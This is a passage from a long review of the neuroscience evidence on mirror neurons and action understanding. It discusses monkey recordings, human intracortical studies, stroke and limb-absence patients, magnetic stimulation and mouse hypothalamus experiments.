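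Neither figure shows how many matches would occur by chance. Suppose an experimenter tests four grips, and each neuron's preferred grip when the monkey acts is unrelated to its preferred grip when the monkey watches. A quarter of the neurons will still have the same preferred grip in both conditions, and a looser definition of a match will include more. Csibra proposed a test against chance in 2005. Papadourakis and Raos compared grip preferences in 2019 and found so few matches that they attributed them to chance.

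### Three experiments on goals

Three well-known experiments suggested that mirror neurons respond to the goal of an action as well as its appearance. In 2001 Umiltà and colleagues showed a monkey food on a table, hid the food behind a screen, and had a person reach behind the screen. Some mirror neurons fired although the monkey could not see the grasp. They did not fire when the monkey had seen that nothing was behind the screen, although the visible movement was the same.

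The result shows that the neurons' activity depended on what the monkey knew about the scene, but not that the monkey attributed a goal to the person. If the monkey remembered the food, as Hickok suggests, it may just have been preparing to take it, and it would have had nothing to prepare for when the table was empty.

Kohler and colleagues reported in 2002 that some neurons fired both when a monkey broke a peanut or tore paper and when it only heard the sound of these actions. The neurons therefore weren't responding just to the shape of a moving hand, but Hickok's explanation that the monkey had learned to link the sound with the action remains possible.

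Fogassi and colleagues (2005) came closest to testing whether neurons distinguish intentions. They recorded from the inferior parietal lobule, a region further back in the brain, while a person grasped something either to eat it or to put it in a container. Many neurons fired more for one kind of grasp than the other, before the person began the next act.

At least two other explanations are possible. A container was in view when the person was going to use it, so the neurons might have responded to the scene. The grasps may also have differed slightly, as Jeannerod suggested, so a neuron sensitive to speed or hand shape could appear to code the goal. Chatzimichail and colleagues cite recordings by Bonini and colleagues in which the grip varied. In that study, 70.9% of the ventral premotor neurons were selective for the grip, and only 12.8% coded the goal alone.

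Csibra relied on early reports that mirror neurons did not respond to mimed grasps. Those reports have also become weaker evidence for goal coding, because later studies, summarised by Chatzimichail and colleagues, found that most mirror neurons do respond to movements without an object, although less strongly. The weaker response is not enough to rule out neurons that follow the movement itself.

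### Testing for a shared code

Pomper and colleagues separate two hypotheses that researchers had often combined in these experiments. The first is that mirror neurons represent an action the same way whether the monkey watches or performs it. The second is that this shared code gives the monkey a special understanding of the action it watches. They argue that a shared code is necessary for the second hypothesis but not enough to prove it.

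Their experiment tested only for a shared code. The three look-alike objects stood on a rotating table, and each allowed only one of the three actions. The table turned in the dark to bring one object in front of the monkey or the human actor, and a coloured light indicated the right action. The monkeys also performed their actions in the dark, so the sight of their own hands could not make performing an action resemble watching it.

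The researchers divided the action into 12 intervals, from the release of a start button to the reward. With 177 mirror neurons, this gave 2,124 combinations of a neuron and an interval. In 458 of these the neuron's firing distinguished the watched actions, and in 274 of the 458 it also distinguished the performed ones. Only those 274 could contain a shared code, and the researchers checked them in three ways:

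| Test for a shared code | Intervals that passed, out of 274 | Neurons with at least one such interval, out of 177 | More than expected by chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action has the same firing rate in both conditions | 28 | 23 | No |
| The same action has the highest or lowest rate in both conditions | 84 | 38 | Yes |
| A classifier trained on performed actions can identify watched ones | 64 | 32 | Yes |

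Some coding is therefore shared, but mostly only briefly. Nearly all the neurons with a shared code in one interval had a different code or none in others. Only two or three neurons, depending on the test, used the performing code whenever they distinguished the watched actions.

The researchers then trained classifiers on all 177 neurons together. Classifiers trained on watched actions identified every watched action correctly at the moment the object reached its target position. Those trained on performed actions identified at most 50–60% of the watched actions correctly, compared with 33% by chance. The neurons therefore carried enough information to identify the watched action, but classifiers that relied on the motor code could extract only part of it.

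Pomper and colleagues simulated the brain using only the neurons that match, which they chose separately for each interval. This raised the accuracy to as much as 80%. But another brain region could do the same only if it switched between groups of neurons within fractions of a second, and it would be less accurate than a region that learned the watching code and used all the neurons. These results are strong evidence against the idea that F5 as a whole replays the watched action as if the monkey were performing it. A small group of neurons might still do so for part of the action.

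### How one neuron can carry two codes

A neuron can respond in both conditions without coding the actions in the same way because its firing rate has two parts. One part is the average rise for all the actions, and the other is how the rate for each action differs from that average. Suppose a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second at rest and has these rates during the task:

| | Lift | Twist | Shift | Average |
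|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey performs | 22 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Monkey watches | 13 | 17 | 15 | 15 |

The neuron responds in both conditions, since its average rate rises by 15 when the monkey acts and by 10 when it watches. This shared rise shows only that some action is taking place. The rates for the three actions differ from the average by +2, −2 and 0 when the monkey performs them and by −2, +2 and 0 when it watches them, so an above-average rate means a lift when the monkey is performing and a twist when it is watching.

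A neuron could easily behave this way if it receives signals from several places. Motor planning might drive it during performance and vision during observation, and the two inputs need not be strongest for the same action. The monkey's position also matters. In Pomper and colleagues' experiment, the monkey sat opposite the human actor, so an object the actor shifted to the right moved to the monkey's left.

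The firing of mirror neurons can depend on factors that have little to do with which action the monkey sees. Caggiano and colleagues found that many of them respond differently depending on whether the watched action is within the monkey's reach. Others change their firing with the reward the monkey expects. Kraskov and colleagues found some whose firing rises when the monkey acts and falls when it watches, or the other way round. An experimenter who checks only whether a cell's firing rate changes will count all these cells as mirror neurons.

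Pomper and colleagues suggest that the neurons may represent the pursuit of a goal from the observer's point of view. The pursuit could be the actor's, or the observer could have adopted the goal as its own. The difference matters for understanding, because a monkey that expects juice whenever the object reaches its target might want the object to get there without representing what the actor wants.

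### Similar patterns in different populations

Comparing whole populations has produced more evidence of similarity, but the studies do not all measure the same thing. In *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex*, Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov (2020) recorded 115 neurons in F5 and 187 in primary motor cortex, which controls the muscles more directly, while two macaques grasped an object, watched a person grasp it or held still after a red light. They also recorded activity in the monkeys' arm and hand muscles and discarded trials in which a monkey tensed them when it should have been still.

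Of the 302 neurons, 169 responded both when the monkey acted and when it watched. F5 represented the grasps similarly in both conditions. In primary motor cortex, the activity during watching was closer to the activity when the monkey held still after the red light. Jerjian and colleagues suggest that this activity may help the monkey withhold its own movement. A dual response could therefore be part of how the monkey avoids copying an action, which would require little understanding of the action.

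Some cells in primary motor cortex send signals directly to the spinal cord. In these cells, the similarity depends strongly on timing. While the object was lit but the monkey did not yet know whether it would act, the correlation between the two conditions was above 0.9. Early in the reach it fell to 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero. The correlation became significant again when the hand held the object.

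These correlations compare how active each neuron is in the two conditions, so they can be high even if the neurons do not distinguish the grips. The grip affected the responses of 216 of the 302 neurons during the monkey's own actions, but only 59 during observation. This may partly explain why Jerjian and colleagues found more similarity in F5 than Pomper and colleagues, who asked whether the code for one action could be used to recognise another.

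The same problem affects a measure that Mazurek and colleagues used in 2018. They calculated how similar each neuron's activity was during performed and watched actions, and many neurons appeared to have a shared code. Pomper and colleagues object that the similarity is also high when a neuron does not distinguish the actions. For example, a neuron that fires at 20 spikes per second for every grasp, performed or watched, would look like a perfect match, even though its firing rate does not indicate which grasp it was.

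Mazurek and colleagues also found that populations of premotor mirror neurons went through similar sequences of states in both conditions, while those in primary motor cortex did so less reliably. But a similar sequence may just mean that both kinds of trial involve waiting, reaching and holding. An observer could follow these stages without knowing which grip the person was using.

Zhao and Schieber (2025), in *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, avoided this problem by analysing only the differences between actions. Three monkeys reached for, grasped and manipulated four objects, then watched a person do the same. At each millisecond, the firing rates of all the mirror neurons gave one point per object in a space with one dimension per neuron. Four points span at most three dimensions, so a three-dimensional slice of the space was enough to describe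 how the population distinguished the objects at that moment.

They then measured the angle between the slices for performing and watching. The angle would be 0° if the population used the same combinations of neurons in both conditions, and 90° if the combinations had nothing in common. In two monkeys the angles were only slightly smaller than those between random slices. The third monkey showed some overlap, and it is not clear why.

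Zhao and Schieber could still partly align the activity by moving both sets of points into a new common space. For example, in both conditions the pattern for the sphere could be close to the pattern for one of the cylinders and far from the pattern for the button, even though different combinations of neurons produced them. Four objects give few distances to match, so a partial alignment is fairly weak evidence.

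Some population evidence points to a shared code rather than separate ones. In *Shared population-level dynamics in monkey premotor cortex during solo action, joint action* (2022), monkeys pushed on a joystick to steer a cursor or watched a partner steer it. Activity in dorsal premotor cortex was widely shared between acting and watching, and it distinguished the direction of the cursor better than it distinguished the tasks. But the monkeys saw a moving cursor in every task, so the activity could have reflected the cursor's movement, regardless of who controlled it.

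The code for watching may not even be specific to the actions of living things. Albertini, Lanzilotto and colleagues (2021), in *Largely shared neural codes for biological and nonbiological observed movements*, recorded from two other premotor areas in monkeys and found that the codes for watching biological and non-biological movements were largely the same, but differed from the codes for performing actions. This is hard to explain if the neurons mainly match what the monkey sees to its own movements.

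### Tracking the movement

In their 2026 study, Chatzimichail, Raos and colleagues investigated what information a partly shared code contains. The neurons they recorded included 285 mirror neurons and 148 that responded only when the monkey acted. In separate sessions, they used motion capture to record the positions and speeds of the thumb, index finger and wrist, and the distance between thumb and finger, for both the monkeys and the human actor.

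The researchers could predict the hand's movement from the neurons' activity, and the activity from the movement. Any two signals that change smoothly over about a second can be easy to predict from each other, so the researchers also tested short segments. A 200-millisecond segment from early in the movement was enough to predict activity that distinguished the grips, while segments from the wrong time were much less useful. The neurons therefore seem to follow details of the movement and not just its general timing.

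The neurons that responded only during the monkey's own actions tracked its movements about as well as the mirror neurons did. The firing of 121 of the 129 analysed was related to how long the movement took. Tracking the monkey's own movements is therefore an ordinary property of premotor cortex. Mirror neurons are unusual because they also track somebody else's hand movements. In 189 of 240 mirror neurons, firing was related to how long those movements took.

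A model trained on the monkey's activity while watching could predict the monkey's own hand movements from its activity while acting, but a model trained on acting could not predict the human's hand movements from the monkey's activity while watching. Chatzimichail and colleagues suggest that acting adds components that watching lacks. An observer that relied on its motor code to interpret other people would need the second kind of prediction, from acting to watching, to work.

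For 67 of the 240 mirror neurons, the ranking of grips by response was similar in both conditions. These neurons accounted for all the successful cross-decoding in the original activity. The others contributed only after the researchers projected the activity into a space chosen to maximise the match. So the population result does not mean that every neuron contributes to a hidden common code.

One weakness of the study is that it paired each object with only one grip. Chatzimichail and colleagues reply that in their earlier work, movement explained more of the activity than objects did, but they accept that a better experiment would vary the grip on the same object.

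The findings support weaker conclusions about understanding than some of the coverage implied. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain’s mirror neurons*, quotes Raos's warning that the study does not establish what causal role the neurons play in understanding others. Raos adds that tracking movement is compatible with coding goals, because the way people move can reveal what they want. An observer could infer goals this way only when different goals produce different movements.

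### Recordings from human motor and parietal cortex

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people. They mostly do so in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, including people with paralysis who are testing devices that turn brain activity into commands.

*Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions in human posterior parietal and motor cortex* (Bougou, Gamez and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the study with two paralysed participants. It compared motor cortex with the superior parietal lobule, a region near the top of the brain towards the back. The participants either intended to lift, slide or rotate an object, or only watched a video of the action. The table gives the percentage of responsive units that responded in both conditions, followed by the highest accuracy that classifiers reached in identifying the action (chance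 was 33%).

| | Motor cortex | Superior parietal lobule |
|---|---|---|
| Units that responded in both conditions | 12.4% | 35.4% |
| Trained and tested on intending | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Trained and tested on watching | 54.9% | 84.9% |
| Trained on intending, tested on watching | 48.6% | 81.9% |
| Trained on watching, tested on intending | 63.9% | 93.0% |

The parietal neurons used a similar code for intending and watching, but the motor cortex neurons mostly did not. As in the monkeys, classifiers generalized better from watching to acting than from acting to watching. A classifier trained on watching even did better on intended actions than on watched ones, which can happen if both conditions contain a similar pattern that is much clearer when the person intends to move.

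Some of the overlap could come from the videos, because the participants also saw the movement while intending it. To check this, one participant repeated the task while looking at a still picture of a hand. The parietal code still transferred in both directions, although less well. In motor cortex, only the transfer from watching to intending remained.

Bougou and colleagues also tested whether the parietal response to a watched action is automatic. One participant was told to make a movement and then saw a video that might show a different one. There were four possible combinations of hand and action, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When he carried out the instruction and could ignore the video, a classifier could not identify the action in the video from his parietal activity. When only the video mattered, the classifier's accuracy rose to 66.3%. When he had to follow the instruction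 and then answer a question about the video, it was 52.9%.

He saw the same kind of video each time, so the difference must come from what he was trying to do. This is a problem for the idea that seeing an action automatically activates the observer's code for performing it. The response might reflect attention, which would make it a result of processing the action rather than the means of recognising it.

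The motor cortex recordings raise a more direct problem for the sensorimotor account. Even when the participant had to answer a question about the video, the classifier could not identify the action from motor cortex activity. If he answered correctly, he recognised an action that these neurons did not detectably represent. But the electrodes covered a small part of motor cortex and did not cover the human equivalent of F5, so the relevant neurons could have been elsewhere.

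However, the same electrodes also recorded fast electrical fluctuations, which combine the activity of many nearby cells, and these showed clear responses to watched actions throughout the recorded parts of motor cortex. Brain scans are more closely related to this kind of signal than to the spikes of individual neurons, so a scan could show strong "mirror" activity in a region where few neurons fire much during observation.

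### The dot pattern that became a hand

Jacob Gusman and colleagues also recorded from the motor cortex of two people with paralysis, as part of the BrainGate trial of brain-computer interfaces, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The participants watched animations of a human hand, a human-like robot hand, a three-pronged claw and a cube making simple gripping movements (Brown University, *Brain-computer interface study sheds light on neural activity during observation*, 2026).

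The human hand produced the strongest response, and responses weakened as the gripper looked less human. Both the number of active neurons and their firing rates followed this pattern. When the participants tried to make the grip while watching, the activity was similar for all the grippers. The signals for attempting a movement seem to have been much larger than those for watching it.

Gusman concludes that specialised mirror neurons do not produce the response. The graded pattern does not quite prove this, since a specialised neuron could also fire more for a hand than for a claw, but it is evidence against a mechanism that responds to humans and not at all to machines. The pattern is also consistent with Albertini and colleagues' finding in monkeys, because a population can respond less strongly to a claw and still use the same code to distinguish its movements.

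In another part of the study, the participants saw moving dots that represented a hand, with some versions much harder to recognise than others. During an exploratory session, one participant suddenly said he had figured out what the dots were, before anybody had told him. His neurons then responded more strongly to the animations, including the less human-like ones.

The picture stayed the same in this episode while the participant's interpretation changed. His larger motor response came after he recognised the hand, which fits Csibra's view that mirroring follows interpretation. If the response had helped him recognise the hand, we would expect it to have come first. *Observation-Related Activity in Human Motor Cortex Increases with Effector Anthropomorphicity*, a preprint on the same kind of experiment, also reports that activity was related to how human-like the stimuli seemed to the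 participant.

But there are several other explanations. The participant may have become more alert when he solved the puzzle, or he may have started to imagine moving his own hand. The time he spoke is only a rough guide to when he recognised the hand. A weak motor response could have helped him see it shortly before he spoke, and then grown once he was sure. Recognising a hand is also less than understanding what it is doing or why.

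One case also cannot rule out coincidence. Suppose that activity in motor cortex is equally likely to drift up or down during a session. It would then be higher after the remark half the time, even if recognising the hand had no effect. If eight people each recognised the hand at a different moment, the probability that activity would rise afterwards in all of them by chance would be (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256. The researchers cannot simply repeat the session with the same participant, because he now knows what the dots represent.

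A better experiment would use many dot patterns and many participants. The experimenter could reveal the hidden hand to half the participants at a random time and tell the others something equally surprising but irrelevant. Some patterns should hide a walking dog or a turning wheel instead, to check whether motor cortex responds to recognising a hand or to solving any puzzle. If the response rose only for hands, and only after participants were told about them, that would be much better evidence that recognition causes the motor response.

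### What recordings leave open

Even that experiment would leave open the opposite possibility, that recognition causes a motor response which then improves comprehension. For example, somebody might first see that the dots are a hand and then use her motor system to work out what the hand is about to grasp. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the motor response and test whether she still understands the action.

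The timing of responses provides some clues about whether one region drives another, but they are often ambiguous. In Bougou and colleagues' recordings, parietal neurons responded about 0.7 seconds before motor cortex neurons when the participants intended an action, but the timing did not differ significantly when they watched one. Even a clear lead would not show that one region drives the other, because a third region could send signals to both and reach one sooner.

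Decoding has a similar limit, because a classifier can find information about a watched action in premotor cortex that the rest of the brain never uses. This is true whether the codes for watched and performed actions are separate or shared, so the failure of strict mirroring in F5 does not prove that its neurons are useless for understanding.

There is also very little evidence about what the monkeys understood. In the experiments on shared codes, they watched the actions but did not have to identify the goal, predict the next step or choose between two intentions. If a classifier can identify a lift from the activity of a monkey's neurons, those neurons distinguish lifts from twists, but the monkey may not know what the person is trying to do.

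## Brain damage, brain stimulation and bodies that cannot perform the action

To find out whether observers use their motor representations to understand actions, researchers disturb people's motor systems or study people who have lost or never had the relevant part, then test their comprehension. One person with normal comprehension of an action and no motor plan for it would refute the claim that motor representations are necessary for comprehension. Motor representations could still contribute, in which case people without them might do well on most tests but be slower or less accurate on some.

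### Stroke patients who recognise what they cannot perform

Strokes in the left half of the brain often cause apraxia, a loss of skilled action not explained by weakness or numbness. A patient may have a firm grip but be unable to show how to use a comb. According to *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia*, the first report of brain-damaged patients with trouble recognising gestures appeared at the same time as the first description of apraxia, and many later studies found the two problems together.

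In 2007, Negri and colleagues tested 37 patients with left-hemisphere strokes. Those who were worse at using tools also tended to be worse at recognising actions. But six patients recognised mimed actions normally although they used tools badly, and several others showed the reverse.

In *Shared and Distinct Neuroanatomic Regions Critical for Tool-related Action Production and Recognition*, Tarhan, Watson and Buxbaum (2015) point out a difficulty with each group. Performing an action includes late steps, closer to the muscles, that recognising it does not need. The six patients might therefore have kept the relevant motor knowledge and failed only at these late steps. The patients with the reverse pattern might have lost the knowledge but used the tools well because the feel of a real tool guides the hand.

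To avoid the second problem, Tarhan and colleagues had 131 patients mime using ten familiar tools with their left hand, which the stroke had affected less. Coders then scored the posture of the hand and arm and the size and timing of the movement. In the recognition test, the patients read and heard a phrase such as "combing hair" and chose between a video of that action and a video of a related one, such as brushing teeth. The researchers left out any action whose name a patient did not understand.

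Of the 131 patients, 48 scored abnormally low only on production, 9 only on recognition and 47 on both. The average scores were 79.9% for production and 88.3% for recognition. Guessing could explain why recognition looks more robust, because patients chose between two videos. If a patient knows a fraction k of the actions and guesses the rest, her expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 88.3% then corresponds to knowing about 77% of the actions, slightly below the production average.

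Individual patients provide better evidence that the two abilities can come apart:

| | Production | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 125 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Patient 90 | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Patient 111 | 97.5% | 70.8% |
| Patient 38 | 36.1% | 89.5% |
| Average of healthy controls | 94.9% | 97.5% |

Patients 125 and 90, aged 79 and 80, performed actions equally badly, but patient 125 recognised every action while patient 90 did no better than chance. Patient 111 mimed using the tools better than the average control but had clear trouble recognising actions, so he and patient 125 show a double dissociation between performing and recognising actions. Patient 38 had the largest lesion in the group and still recognised nearly 90% of the actions.

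### Why groups and individuals can disagree

Across the whole group, production and recognition still had a correlation of 0.44 after Tarhan and colleagues controlled for lesion size. Differences in production therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in recognition (0.44² ≈ 0.19), which is consistent with the existence of patients like 125 and 111.

The correlation might arise because performing and recognising actions use the same machinery, or because they use separate machinery in neighbouring parts of the brain, so that one blocked artery often damages both. Adjusting for lesion size does not fully settle this, because lesions of equal size can be in different places.

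Single cases can also mislead. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) note in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* that the test they had used to compare one person with a control group detects a deficit of two standard deviations only about 60% of the time. If 15 patients all had a deficit of that size, the test would classify about six of them as normal. A few normal scores in a large group are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

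Repeated testing of the same person helps with this problem. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whom researchers followed for three years while a disease gradually destroyed tissue in his premotor cortex, primary motor cortex, inferior frontal gyrus and other regions that control action. Many researchers consider the inferior frontal gyrus a human equivalent of the monkeys' area F5. J.R. became steadily worse at performing actions, but he continued to recognise them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. The disease may have spared some of the relevant tissue, but if recognition depended on these regions, his recognition would probably have become at least somewhat worse.

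Rumiati (2010) thought that no convincing theory yet explained both the associations and the dissociations, and suggested that patients' strategies might be part of the explanation. For example, one patient might recognise a mimed action by imagining doing it, and another by remembering what it looks like, so the same lesion could affect them differently.

### Where the damage is

Tarhan and colleagues also mapped which parts of the brain mattered for each task. They divided the brain into cubes one millimetre wide, called voxels, and tested for each voxel whether patients with damage there had lower scores. Damage at 18,588 voxels was associated with poorer recognition. Of these, 17,018 were in one cluster towards the back of the brain, mostly in the temporal lobe, and only 865 were in a frontal cluster that included part of the inferior frontal gyrus.

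They then looked for damage that impaired one ability more than a patient's score on the other would predict. Damage to primary motor cortex and the inferior parietal lobule disproportionately impaired production. This fits poorly with the sensorimotor account, because the inferior parietal lobule is one of the regions where researchers found mirror neurons in monkeys. Damage to an area at the border of the temporal and occipital lobes disproportionately impaired recognition. That area overlaps a region that processes visual motion.

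Damage a little further forward, in the posterior middle temporal gyrus, impaired both abilities. Tarhan and colleagues suggest that this region stores more abstract knowledge of actions, which people need both to recognise an action and to perform it on request. If so, the two abilities share something closer to a concept than to a motor plan. They also found a smaller shared area in the frontal lobe, which could contribute motor simulation or help with the general mental control that both tasks require.

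The map also helps to explain why only nine patients had trouble with recognition alone. The area that mattered most for recognition is slightly outside the part of the brain that these strokes usually damage. The pattern may therefore be rare more because of how the arteries are laid out than because recognition depends on production.

### Patients whose comprehension suffers

Other lesion studies suggest a larger role for the motor system. Together, they link poorer action recognition with damage to premotor and parietal regions as well as temporal ones.

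The most specific patient evidence concerns sounds. *The sound of actions in apraxia* tested 28 patients with left-hemisphere damage and 7 with right-hemisphere damage on matching sounds to pictures. Those with limb apraxia had particular trouble with the sounds of hand actions, while those with apraxia of the mouth and face had trouble with mouth sounds. Poor hearing or attention would not explain why the difficult sounds matched the affected body part. However, the brain might also organise its concepts of actions by body part, in which case a lesion could damage the concept and the motor plan together.

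People with spinal cord injuries are a useful comparison because they cannot move their legs, but the injury leaves the brain intact. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that they recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did. This shows that recognition does not require a body that can currently perform the action. It does not refute the sensorimotor account, because many people with such injuries walked for years beforehand, and their brains may have kept the motor representations.

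Fazio (2009) tested comprehension with almost no use of language. Patients who had lost some language after frontal damage watched short films and put four stills from each in order. They had trouble with human actions but not with physical events. The result supports a role for the frontal lobe in comprehending actions. It fits less well with the idea that comprehension and performance fail together, because these patients did not have apraxia.

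The damaged region may help people to put acts in sequence, whether or not it holds the plan for each act. A similar problem can follow damage elsewhere in the brain. Caligiore, Pezzulo and colleagues (2013), in *The contribution of brain sub-cortical loops*, describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, who were worse than healthy people at arranging pictures of separate acts into a meaningful sequence.

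### People born without arms

Stroke patients once had normal motor plans and may have kept some of them. People born without arms have never performed most arm and hand actions, so they provide a stricter test of whether a motor plan is necessary to understand an action. Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared five such people with controls in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), and added three more in their 2023 study.

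In the first experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. They saw each action in 14 versions of increasing length, starting with a third of a second, and tried to name it after each one. The typical participant needed about 0.9 seconds of video to name an action, in both the group with arms and the group without. The data were about six times more likely if the people without arms did at least as well as the controls than if they did worse.

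The second experiment made the task harder by showing the actor only as 12 moving dots at his main joints. It used 20 arm actions and 20 other actions, such as walking backward. In an earlier check that the arms mattered, the researchers removed the elbow and wrist dots, and another group of volunteers recognised only 8% of the arm actions, compared with 88% with all the dots.

In 2016 Vannuscorps and Caramazza argued, on the basis of two of their five participants, that vision alone can handle even these very poor displays. Compared with the controls, three participants did relatively badly on arm actions, but the other two did slightly better on them than on the other actions. The researchers later calculated that about 30% of people with typical limbs would have shown a larger advantage for arm actions than those two did. The two could therefore have done worse on arm actions than they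 would have if they had had arms.

The larger group gave a different result:

| Median number recognised, out of 20 | People born without arms | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Arm actions shown as dots | 10 | 14 |
| Other actions shown as dots | 18 | 17 |

These figures exclude one participant who was born without legs as well as arms. She did worse than the controls on both kinds of action, as expected if people use motor simulation for displays like these. In a third experiment, an actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, and the people without arms recognised almost all of them, so the actions themselves were familiar to them.

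Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description of how it looks. When the match fails, they can silently copy the movement, which may keep it in memory for longer or help them realise which action they are copying. Similarly, some people who can no longer recognise letters by sight trace a letter with a finger and identify it from the movement.

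By a rough calculation, copying could help a lot with dots but have no visible effect with ordinary videos. Suppose vision alone recognises half of the arm actions shown as dots, and copying corrects a fraction r of the failures. The controls recognised 70%, so 0.5 + 0.5r = 0.7 and r is 0.4. With ordinary videos, the people without arms missed only about 0.1 of an action out of 20 on average, so correcting 40% of their failures would add less than 0.05 of an action. The first experiment is more informative about ordinary videos, because both groups had room to improve and the people without arms were no slower.

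### Whether they use another route

Defenders of the sensorimotor account can reply that people without arms use other parts of their bodies. Brain scans show that these people activate regions for moving the mouth and legs when they watch hand actions. Someone who cuts paper with her feet might understand cutting with scissors through a motor plan for her feet.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza answer that an observer has to recognise cutting before she can activate her own way of doing it, since a plan for moving the foot does not resemble the movement of a hand. This is convincing for plans that share only a goal, but less so for simpler features that hands and feet can share, such as a rhythm or a closing movement. Caligiore and colleagues also suggest that a motor system could learn to predict how an action unfolds without being able to produce it. Such an observer would use her motor system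 but would have no plan for the action.

Another reply is that people born without arms develop unusually good vision for actions, so their results show how a brain can adapt but not how most people recognise actions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* acknowledges the same possibility for people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions efficiently. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this unlikely, because patients like J.R. lost their abilities as adults and had less time to adapt. People without limbs also use much the same brain network as other people when they recognise actions.

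A further difficulty is that only three of the eight participants had no arms or hands at all. Another had working hands attached just below her shoulders and could presumably copy some finger movements. But this does not explain all the normal results, because each of the first five participants did as well as the controls with mimed actions, and one of them had no upper limbs.

Some of the usual evidence for simulation is also unreliable. People take longer to decide whether a picture shows a left or right hand when the hand is in an awkward position, and many researchers have inferred that people do the task by imagining moving their own hand into that position. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* reports the same effect in a man who was born without arms and had never felt phantom ones, so he must have used some other knowledge of how hands move.

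### Magnetic stimulation

Magnetic stimulation avoids the problem of lifelong adaptation because it only briefly disturbs a normal brain. The experiment by Michael and colleagues (2014) is especially informative because it compared two body parts. Participants saw a cue that gave the context, watched a hand or mouth action, and chose which of three items matched it. As Catmur describes, disturbing the part of premotor cortex that controls the hand made people worse at judging hand actions but not mouth actions. Disturbing the mouth area made them worse at judging mouth actions but not hand actions. A general distraction, such as the noise of the machine, would have affected judgements of both.

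The step of comprehension that the pulses disturbed is harder to identify. Catmur attributes the similar losses on the simple and harder tasks to perception alone, an inference that a hypothetical example can test. Suppose people perceive the action correctly 90% of the time and, when they do, choose the right object 80% of the time. Without guessing, they would score 90% on the simple task and 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% on the harder one.

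| | Simple task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 90% | 72% |
| Perception falls to 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Perception falls to 80% and choice of object to 70% | 80% | 56% |

If the pulses impair only perception, scores on the two tasks fall by 10 and 8 percentage points. If they also impair the choice of object, scores fall by 10 and 16. An experiment needs many trials to distinguish a fall of 10 points from one of 16, so the lack of a significant difference between the tasks is only weak evidence that the pulses did not affect the choice of object. Catmur is still right that the results do not show an effect on anything beyond perception.

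Other stimulation experiments have similar limits. Catmur cites studies in which stimulating the motor system made people worse at telling actions apart visually, judging the weight of an object from the way somebody grasped it, and predicting how an action would continue. Judging weight requires more than telling two movements apart, because the observer must infer something she cannot see. But she could do this without knowing why the person picked up the object.

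Thompson, Bird and Catmur used matched questions in 2022, which are better suited to separating the grades. They concluded that mirror neuron regions contribute to identifying actions but not the intentions behind them.

The body-part result does not rule out Catmur's worry that the pulses impair perception by spreading to sensory regions, because the hand area might be connected mainly to visual regions that process hands. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that several studies found larger effects in people who had difficulty with the task, which fits their view that motor simulation is a backup for hard cases.

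### Silencing attack neurons in mice

A stroke or magnetic pulse that affects dual-response neurons also affects their neighbours. In mice, researchers can control chosen types of cell much more precisely, for example by making them sensitive to light. In 2023, Yang and colleagues studied possible mirror neurons for aggression in the mouse hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control basic drives.

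The ventromedial hypothalamus helps to cause attacks. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing one small part of it stops male mice from attacking each other, while activating that part with light makes them attack females and even inanimate objects. *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* describes experiments on narrower groups of cells there, which researchers identified by their hormone receptors. Inhibiting these cells reduced attacks, and activating them increased attacks.

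These are strong causal results about behaviour, but they do not test understanding. A mouse that stops attacking may still know that two other mice are fighting. To test this, an experimenter could silence the cells only while a mouse watches one animal defeat another, then let the mouse choose which of the two to approach. If mice normally avoid the winner but don't after the silencing, the cells probably help them learn something from the fight. The experimenter would also have to check that the silencing had not simply made the mice less afraid or unable to tell the two animals apart.

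### Which grades of comprehension survive

People who have lost the motor plan for a familiar action can still tell it apart from other actions when they see it clearly, but they become less accurate when the display is poor. There is little evidence that motor loss slows recognition, although Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that the earlier tests of individuals could have missed a moderate delay.

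There is less evidence about identifying goals, but some suggests that this ability survives too. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that people who could not copy an action were still as good as controls at using fine details of the movement to predict its most likely outcome. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) also found that observers' eyes can anticipate an action normally without a matching motor plan (*Typical predictive eye movements during action observation without effector-specific motor simulation*).

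The same work suggests that the ability to infer what an actor is thinking can also survive. But participants in these tests judge a mental state from one movement, and longer-range intentions depend more on context. A motor plan would probably help even less in inferring those intentions, since knowing how to lift a cup does not let an observer predict that somebody will skip dinner.

Whether losing the ability to perform actions also impairs a concept depends on what the concept is about. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a patient, A.A., who had trouble performing meaningful actions and had also lost some of his knowledge of them. He could still name tools and match objects by what they are for. Someone like him might know that a comb is for tidying hair but be unsure how the hand moves when using it. His case is consistent with the view that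 motor knowledge is part of some action concepts, but one lesion could also have damaged two separate systems.

The evidence that motor representations are not necessary for understanding actions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do not contribute. *Reflections on Gregory Hickok's The myth of mirror neurons* similarly argues that mirror neurons are not the basis of action understanding but that Hickok goes too far in denying the motor system a significant role. It is harder to judge how far that role extends to concepts, because most of these experiments used naming or matching. A patient can match "combing hair" to the right video just by noticing that the hand is near the head. A better test would be to tell the patient that the comb has lost its teeth and ask what the person holding it will do next.

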